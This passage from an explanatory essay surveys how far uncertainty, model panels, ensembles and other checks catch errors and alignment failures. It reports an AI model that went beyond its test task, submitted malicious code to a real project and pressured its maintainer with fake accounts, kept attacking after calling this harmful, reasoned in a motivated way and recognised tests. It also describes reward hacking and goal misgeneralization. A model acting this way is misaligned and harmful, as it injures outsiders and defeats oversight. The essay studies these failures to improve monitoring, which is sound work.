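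Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while false agreement is 10%. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Without labels, a shared flip can't be distinguished from two models agreeing on the truth.

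The two-worlds argument also proves that no unlabelled count of verdicts can reveal how many shared flips there are, because swapping which claim in a pair is true changes none of the verdicts. A model that has thoroughly learned the arthritis myth should accept that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and reject that it does not. Two models that both do this add nothing to the floor.

How much false agreement the floor catches therefore depends on how the models fail. With the tendency to say yes removed, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for the probes. On the three datasets about passages, inference and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their answers were false, but the floor alone could certify only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues had to leave TruthfulQA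 out of this test because its true and false answers are not logical complements.

They also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.64 on new datasets. On TruthfulQA, 40% of the claims that the transferred detector ranked in its top tenth were shared errors, compared with 36% of a random selection. A detector that read both models' activations did no better than one that read only the better model's, and an ordinary truth probe had the highest AUROC, 0.90.

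One ranking needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ordered claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its classification, with the closest first, and reached 0.77 with logistic probes. By design, this method puts errors that both probes make with confidence at the bottom of the ranking.

### Why estimates of overlap differ so much

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm, which covered 71 models, and another that covered 349. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different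 companies. On Helm, sharing a developer raised this rate by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics,

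n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators on sentence pairs that people often read differently, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, though, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

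The figure was higher still for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

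| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong option when two models are both wrong | 60% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Same wrong option among the models that fail a question | 87% |
| Kohli | Wrong verdicts among unanimous ones | 9.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors that another consistently repeats | 9.6% |

These figures have different denominators. Kim and colleagues leave out every question that either model got right, but those are the questions on which a second model would expose the first one's error. Gorbett and colleagues cite another figure from the same Helm data, that two models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all questions. Tan and colleagues include errors that the second model corrects in their denominator, but count only the errors it repeats consistently in their numerator.

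An invented example shows how 60% and 9.6% can both be true of the same two models. Suppose the first model makes 100 self-consistent errors. The second is also wrong on 40 of those questions, and its usual answer matches the first model's wrong answer on 60% of the 40, or 24 questions. If it gives that answer in every sample for 40% of the 24, it consistently repeats 9.6 of the original 100 errors. A monitor that compared one answer from each model would usually miss about 24 errors, so the strict count of 9.6 would understate the number it misses.

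How often models share a wrong answer also depends on the type of question. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, while a free-text question about a person's birthday has hundreds. When Kim and colleagues looked at a leaderboard on which most questions had ten options, overlap between wrong answers fell to 42%, though random choice would have given only 13%. The 87% figure also depends on how many models fail, because if only two do, the most popular wrong option necessarily gets at least half of their votes.

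Some apparent shared errors come from faulty test questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to over 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Manrique and colleagues found that some of the questions nearly every model failed depended on a document the models had not received, or on a court ruling too recent for their training data. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such cases inflate estimates of how often models share errors, although Bradley considers them exceptional.

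None of these studies separates myths from other errors, so the 9.6% figure cannot show how often two models repeat the same myth. Two models could well share myths more often than other errors, because a popular myth appears in almost any large sample of the web, while wrong guesses about an obscure footballer can vary.

### Agreement and dissent in a panel

A user who consults several models sees only their answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. If advisers err independently and each is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, a unanimous verdict from K of them is right with probability

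1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ).

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict on a two-option question is right about 98.6% of the time. Kohli's result on unanimous verdicts suggests how far actual reliability can fall short of what independence would imply.

Dissent is also harder to use as a warning in a large panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will disagree with it in 61% of cases. A monitor that flagged every such split would flag most questions, and the majority would be wrong on almost none of them. Correlation between advisers makes dissent rarer in Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, but it also makes unanimous mistakes more common.

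### Adding disagreement to an uncertainty score

A monitor can combine disagreement between models with the variation in one model's own answers. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 workshop paper, introduced a method of this kind, and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* gives the full account. Let a be the average similarity in meaning between two answers from the first model, and b the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. The method uses three scores:

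- 1 − a, the model's inconsistency (aleatoric uncertainty)
- a − b, the extra disagreement between models (epistemic uncertainty)
- 1 − b, the total

If a model always gives the same answer, its inconsistency is zero. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that answer, the total is 0.6, and a monitor can flag the question. If the other models all repeat the same myth as the first, the total is zero. The first model's self-consistency cancels out of the total, which measures only how far its answers differ from the others'.

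The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. The total score used two answers from each of the five models, and the inconsistency score used ten answers from one model, so both had the same number of answers. On average, the total was the better detector on every task. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC for GPT-4o's answers rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

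The total score also helped detect confident errors. In the 5% of cases where a model's answers were most consistent, other models disagreed with it significantly more when those answers were wrong. This is fairly direct evidence that a second model can catch errors that repeated sampling misses.

The gain on TruthfulQA was smaller. After the researchers removed the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 73.0% using the total score and 75.0% using inconsistency alone, although the total score did better over the full range of thresholds. They attribute the limited gain to questions with several valid answers, on which models disagree even when they are right. Shared misconceptions would also limit the gain, because models would agree when they are wrong, and the results do not distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers warn that the method can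 underestimate uncertainty if all the models have similar training data.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote fails if most voters share a misconception, even if an informed minority knows the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Each person answers a question, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and predicts how others will answer. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can also foresee that many others will get it wrong, as the podcast Data Skeptic explains.

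To see why the method works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it were not. They start with even odds and treat their own opinion as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans towards yes should predict that about 80% of people will say yes, and someone who leans towards no should predict about 71%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 65% say yes, and the average prediction is about 76%. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, with 35% against a predicted 24%, so the method picks it even though most people said yes.

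The example relies on strong assumptions. People's answers have to depend on the truth, and people need a reasonable idea of how their answers depend on it. If 65% would say yes whether the claim was true or false, everyone would predict 65%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. The earlier learner has this problem because they assumed that people repeat the arthritis myth equally often whether or not it is true. The method also needs enough people who know the right answer, or at least have evidence for it.

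The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted, has worked fairly well with human crowds. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It also made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted votes, as one would expect if people who share a misconception are confident in it.

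The result has not carried over to language models so far. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested a version that calculates each answer's expected popularity from how likely one model is to give it, given another model's answer. The method was no better than a majority vote. The paper's explanation is that language models are more capable than human crowds and have weaker systematic biases for the method to correct. Another possible explanation, suggested by the studies of correlated errors, is that too few models in a panel have the right answer when the majority is wrong.

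The Colombian law results are weak evidence that an informed minority of models exists. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. More elaborate voting methods may not help either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates from the pattern of votes, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

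### Retrieved passages

All of these methods use only what the models already learned. Retrieval can add new information by giving the model a passage from an outside source. It cut high-confidence errors by about two-thirds in Xu and colleagues' test, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. Manrique and colleagues cite research in which two commercial legal tools that use retrieval, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time.

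If a retrieved passage is wrong, it can cause a confident error that the model would not otherwise have made. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took 3,000 questions from two datasets and used another model to write plausible but false passages for them. They asked three open models each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with a correct one and 15 times with a false one. With false passages, the models often gave consistently wrong answers.

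Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own but got wrong after it was given a false passage. The model's uncertainty stayed low or fell, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B, although it should ideally have risen because the passage contradicted what the model had learned. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Joe Biden" without a passage, but named "Oliver Trump" as president when it was given a passage saying that he had won the 2024 American election. Its internal scores for the words of its answer were higher with the false passage than without it.

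The setup makes this result less surprising. In the retrieval tests, the prompt told the models to answer only from the sources provided, so a model could follow its instructions, be confident about what the passage said, and still give a false answer. The main measure also averaged only the least uncertain tokens in each response, which could hide uncertainty in the rest. But many real retrieval systems give similar instructions, and a monitor using this measure would have accepted the false answers.

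A passage that doesn't fit the question can make a model less certain. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) paired passages with the wrong questions, and the average entropy of Llama 2's answers rose from 0.39 to 0.90. An uncertainty score may therefore catch the error when a retrieval system fetches an irrelevant page, but miss it when the page is relevant and false. Misleading instructions, like false passages, can leave a model confident in a wrong answer. *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (2024) misled GLM-4V, a model that takes images and text, and found that the model gave confidence above 85% for most of the wrong options it then chose.

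### Databases, proofs, experiments and experts

A curated database avoids some of these problems because people choose what goes into it. Checking a model's output against one, such as Alber and colleagues' medical knowledge graph, can detect a falsehood however confident the model is, although gaps and mistakes in the database limit the check.

Formal proof gives the most certainty where it applies. A proof checker verifies that each step follows from the previous ones and the stated axioms, so a popular mistake in the training text cannot make an invalid proof pass. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Proof also cannot settle questions such as whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, which requires observations of people's hands.

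Observations and experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the training data equally well, as the X-ray study did for knuckles. They are too slow to run for every answer, and some would be unethical. For example, the most direct way to test whether asthma protects people with pneumonia would be to withhold intensive care from a random group of asthmatic patients.

Expert labels are the most widely usable check, but they take a lot of work and can still be wrong. Manrique and colleagues had a legal assistant, a specialist and a committee review 1,084 legal questions. They discarded 42 and edited 93% of the rest at least once, but the "thirty percent (10%)" option remained. Most areas of law had only one specialist reviewer, whose mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

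The benchmark also produced 11,055 free-text answers, too many for experts to grade. Manrique and colleagues therefore used two language models as judges, gave them reference answers written by experts, and compared a separate model judge's scores with experts' scores on a subset. The reference answers matter because they give the judges information from outside the models. When Kim and colleagues instead used one model's answers as the answer key for others, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the first, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the first model had made the same mistake.

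## What uncertainty can and cannot flag in alignment failures

An expert or a database can correct a wrong answer about knuckle-cracking because reliable evidence exists. What people want from an AI system is harder to look up, and a system that gets this wrong may do harm while working competently. One proposal is for the system to track its uncertainty about its goal and, when it is unsure what people want, to ask, defer to a person or choose a cautious action.

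Designers cannot list every possible harm in advance, and a system that stops and asks a person when it is in doubt does not need such a list. People would also spend far less time than if they supervised everything, because they would answer only the cases it is unsure about.

### Two formal versions of caution

Cohen and Hutter (2020) give the idea its strongest guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They define an idealized agent that works as follows:

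1. It considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any action, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. It keeps the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of its belief, such as 95%.
3. It looks for the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst case among those models.
4. It hands the choice to a mentor, who may be a person, if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

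Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that E is not too hard to compute. Let w be the agent's prior probability for a world that matches the real one until E happens and then pays no reward ever again. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.9999, the probability is at least 90%. Raising β to 0.999999 makes it at least 99.9%. The proof relies on the fact that nothing the agent observes before E can distinguish the real world from the one in which E is a disaster. With a large enough β, the disastrous world very probably stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it.

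Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its rate of asking for help falls to zero. These results assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's behaviour is among its models of the mentor. This assumption is mild if the class of models is large enough, but then the agent's calculations are intractable.

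The true world-model includes the reward signal and any errors in it. If people have rewarded flattery since the agent's first day, flattery is not an unprecedented event, so the theorem does not protect against it. As data accumulate, the agent becomes more certain that flattery will be rewarded, and it asks less often.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that is cautious about the goal itself. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. A candidate for the true reward is plausible if the behaviour produced by the written function would score well under that candidate in the environment the designer had in mind.

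"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who designs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward function gives it no penalty. Suppose the robot can cross lava in four steps or go round it in eight, and each step costs one point. Taken literally, Alice's function favours the lava. But another reward function with a 10-point penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so the robot cannot rule it out. Under that function the short route scores −14 and the detour −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

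In simulations, this method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate sensor reading for each terrain. It also worked fairly well when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per location and no label for lava. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The robot had to infer the reward from behaviour planned using those labels, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty about it correctly. A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

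Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect the method to work well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also requires the true reward to be in the set from which the robot infers it. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighting of the three colours that expressed what Alice wanted.

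The 2017 paper also uses a simple model of designers' mistakes and leaves systematic bias to future work. If Alice had tested the robot on grass and wrongly believed that driving on it was harmless, her reward function would count as evidence that it was. In one version of the method, the parameter for how well designers choose rewards acts like a number of demonstrations, so the more the robot trusted Alice, the more certain it would be that driving on grass was harmless.

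### An agent that asks for help too late

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it receives is correct. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When researchers move it, the agent still avoids obstacles, but it jumps over the coin and continues to the right.

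The training levels fit "reach the coin" and "go right" equally well, just as the same training text can fit two different worlds. Adding more levels of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar failure that nobody set up on purpose. An agent had to visit locations in the right order, and during training it could often follow a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner, so researchers could mislead it by swapping in a partner that visited the locations in the worst order.

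Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help prevents this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the expert, on levels where the coin's position varied. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels of the second type. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The researchers did not set a penalty for asking, so they compared methods at equal rates of asking.

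| When the agent asks | Result on levels with a moved coin |
|---|---|
| Its choice of action is uncertain (five versions) | Better than never asking, but worse than asking at random |
| The image looks unlike the training images | Barely better than uncertainty about actions |
| The agent's internal features look unlike those in training | About as good as asking at random |
| At random, with a fixed chance at each step | Better than uncertainty about actions |
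| A separate policy, trained on levels with a moved coin, says to ask | Far better than all the others |

When the agent asked for help because it was uncertain about its actions, it most often did so at the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been. By then it had passed the coin, and it had rarely asked for help when it reached it. Trinh and colleagues object that asking only after a mistake largely defeats the purpose.

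Each threshold was chosen to match a given share of the steps in ordinary levels, such as the least certain 20%. On the new levels, the agent asked for help on almost the same share of steps. Moving the coin therefore barely changed how often the agent was uncertain, even though the agent failed much more often.

Requests triggered by unusual internal features were spread across the level and had no clear connection with the coin. To find out why, the researchers trained two policies to decide when to make requests, using levels where the coin had been moved. The policy that received the raw image made requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that received only the agent's internal features made requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to make requests near ledges, where the coin often lay.

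Both policies did very well, but a real designer would not have the new levels to train on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. During training, the agent could earn its reward by going right, so it had little need to represent the coin separately. An uncertainty score based on those features cannot respond to a change the features leave out.

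These results come from one game with one kind of agent, and a larger model might represent much more of its surroundings. The expert's help was useful, since every method did better than never asking. But random requests did as well as the best practical trigger, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the expert's actions rather than from the timing of the requests.

### When every reward model shares the flaw

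Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. A common version gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. If it finds answers that the reward model overrates, its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

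An ensemble of reward models is a possible defence against overrated answers, because the models may score such answers differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models from different random seeds and tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for differences between the scores. A much larger "gold" reward model replaced human raters, both supplying the preference labels and scoring the final answers.

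In one test, a system drew up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest score. Overoptimization did not occur when the system used the lowest score from several reward models, or when it subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them, even with 25% of the labels flipped at random. With flipped labels, the final answers scored up to about 75% better than those from a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced overoptimization, but removing it also took a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also found that ensembles help when a larger model acts as the judge, including a kind that needs less computation because three scoring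 heads share one network.

Random label errors are much easier to handle than a bias that raters share. If a quarter of all labels are wrong at random, the better answer still wins three comparisons in four, so a reward model can learn the right ranking. If the wrong labels instead all come from comparisons in which one answer flatters the user, they consistently favour flattery, even though the total error rate may be the same.

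In the invented example below, three reward models score a correct answer and a flattering wrong one. The last column shows the average score minus half the variance of the scores.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Flattering, one faulty model | 0.9, 1.1, 8.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Flattering, raters share a bias | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

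When one model is faulty, the plain average selects the flattering answer, but both cautious methods reject it. If the raters share a bias, all three methods select it, and the models' scores vary less for it than for the correct answer. Training more models on the same comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the raters' biased preferences.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles of reward models. They used real human preferences to train models for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, factual summaries, they used labels for whether one text supports another. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models.

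The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about answers that a system had selected or learned to write for a high score. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. These differences made ensembles useful. For the Reddit summaries, answers chosen with the largest single reward models beat the original system's answers 85.3% of the time on average, according to an automatic judge. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members also differed in pretraining.

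But reinforcement learning still found five habits that every member of the ensemble overrated:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons, but about 50% of answers after training.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of wording they shared with the original post doubled too. People had only slightly preferred longer and more copied summaries.
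- Factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

A shared bias could explain the longer summaries, since training greatly amplified a weak preference in the data. Raters had shown no clear preference for lists, so those need another explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from the original comparisons, into a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. Ensembles can therefore miss both well-learned errors and errors on unfamiliar inputs. A score for distance from the training data might do better, but one answer in twelve was already a list, so a single list would not look very unusual. Counting lists across many answers would show the change much more clearly.

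*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this account by proving that an ensemble of unbiased reward models converges on the behaviour that the true reward favours. If the members share a bias, the ensemble converges instead on the behaviour that their biased average favours, because adding members averages out independent errors but not shared ones.

### When the model states that the act is harmful

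Uncertainty may not help if a model judges an action correctly and takes it anyway. A possible example comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity test, examined in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

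During the incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. The full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tests whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to the model's own progress summary, written just before it submitted the code, indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

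With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to state more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Only adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

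The investigation did not measure uncertainty, so it cannot show how well an uncertainty-based detector would have worked. But the pattern suggests a problem for a monitor that repeatedly asks whether an attack would cause harm and measures how much the answers vary. Disagreement should peak at around four clarifications, where "yes" and "no" were about equally common, and fall as the evidence made the answer clearer. Because the attack rate did not fall as well, the monitor's score could be lowest when the model had the clearest evidence that its attack would hurt someone.

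It isn't certain that Mythos 5 "knew better" during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. For example, the model often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

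If the model had reasoned its way to a firm belief that the maintainer was simulated, that belief would resemble a confident error, though one formed during the task instead of in training. In other cases, the model may never have considered whether the maintainer was real. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

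Some of the reasoning contained doubt. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that it was on public GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and should be careful, but then called the set-up "presumably staged". A rule requiring the model to stop and ask at such a moment might have helped, but only if the model followed it, and Mythos 5 did not always follow an explicit instruction not to attack.

### Unfamiliar inputs

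Defenders of the proposal can reply that nobody expects uncertainty to catch every failure. A new deployment brings unfamiliar inputs, and some of the worst failures may occur on them. If they do, even a partial warning would be valuable.

Good evidence supports a version of this reply. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoided lava because its training environment contained none. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* disagreed more as training moved the answers away from the original comparisons, and combining the models improved the results. Coste and colleagues found the same kind of benefit under controlled conditions. Cohen and Hutter proved that an ideal agent's caution about novelty can prevent harms its designers never imagined.

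Uncertainty does not always flag new situations. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of a level was new to the agent, so uncertainty should have helped. But asking for help based on the agent's own action probabilities did worse than asking for help at random. The lists that all the reward models overrated are a second exception. A new input can produce a useful warning only if the model represents what is new about it, and an ensemble can give one only if its members extrapolate differently.

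The reply also does not address flaws that training has reinforced on familiar inputs. If raters have preferred flattery in thousands of comparisons, another flattering answer is not novel in any useful sense.

### Checks that do not rely on the model's doubt

Tests with known answers can find all three kinds of failure, regardless of the model's uncertainty. A tester who moves the coin will soon see that the agent ignores it. A tester can also compare a reward model's scores with careful judgements of answer pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more flattering. A judge with different training data can also help. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when a separate language model assessed the answers than when a larger reward model trained on the same preferences did.

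Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks in which an attack on an outsider was possible but against the rules. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%, and two models never tried. When Mythos 5 stopped short, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

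Such tests find only failures that somebody thinks to look for, and their results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognized more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 32% result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

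An audit of the training data can reveal a problem before anyone runs the model. In CoinRun, an auditor could notice that the coin was at the far right of every level, even though every reward was correct. An audit of preference data could show that raters favour long or flattering answers, but it would probably have missed the lists, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. In the AISI case, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They lacked the detailed information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

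Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, can help clarify what their behaviour leaves unclear. The help-seeking policies for CoinRun served roughly this purpose, because the difference between them suggested that the agent's features did not represent the coin. A designer who learned this before deployment would know that the agent could not be pursuing the coin, however confidently it acted.

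In a case like Mythos 5, a truth probe could in principle detect that a model represents its target as a real person while its written reasoning calls the person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the model's reasoning and answers, which they acknowledge are hard to verify because they come from the model under investigation. A probe would add evidence other than the model's own statements. But if the model had come to represent the target as simulated, the probe would probably classify that false belief as true, as probes did with most of the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

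A simpler check is to ask a separate copy of the model, before a risky action, whether the action is allowed and whom it would affect. The system would block the action if the answer was "it would harm a real person", even if the model was certain. In the AISI experiments, this would have stopped many of the attacks that followed several clarifications. It would have been less effective after few clarifications, because Mythos 5 often answered the same question incorrectly in those cases.
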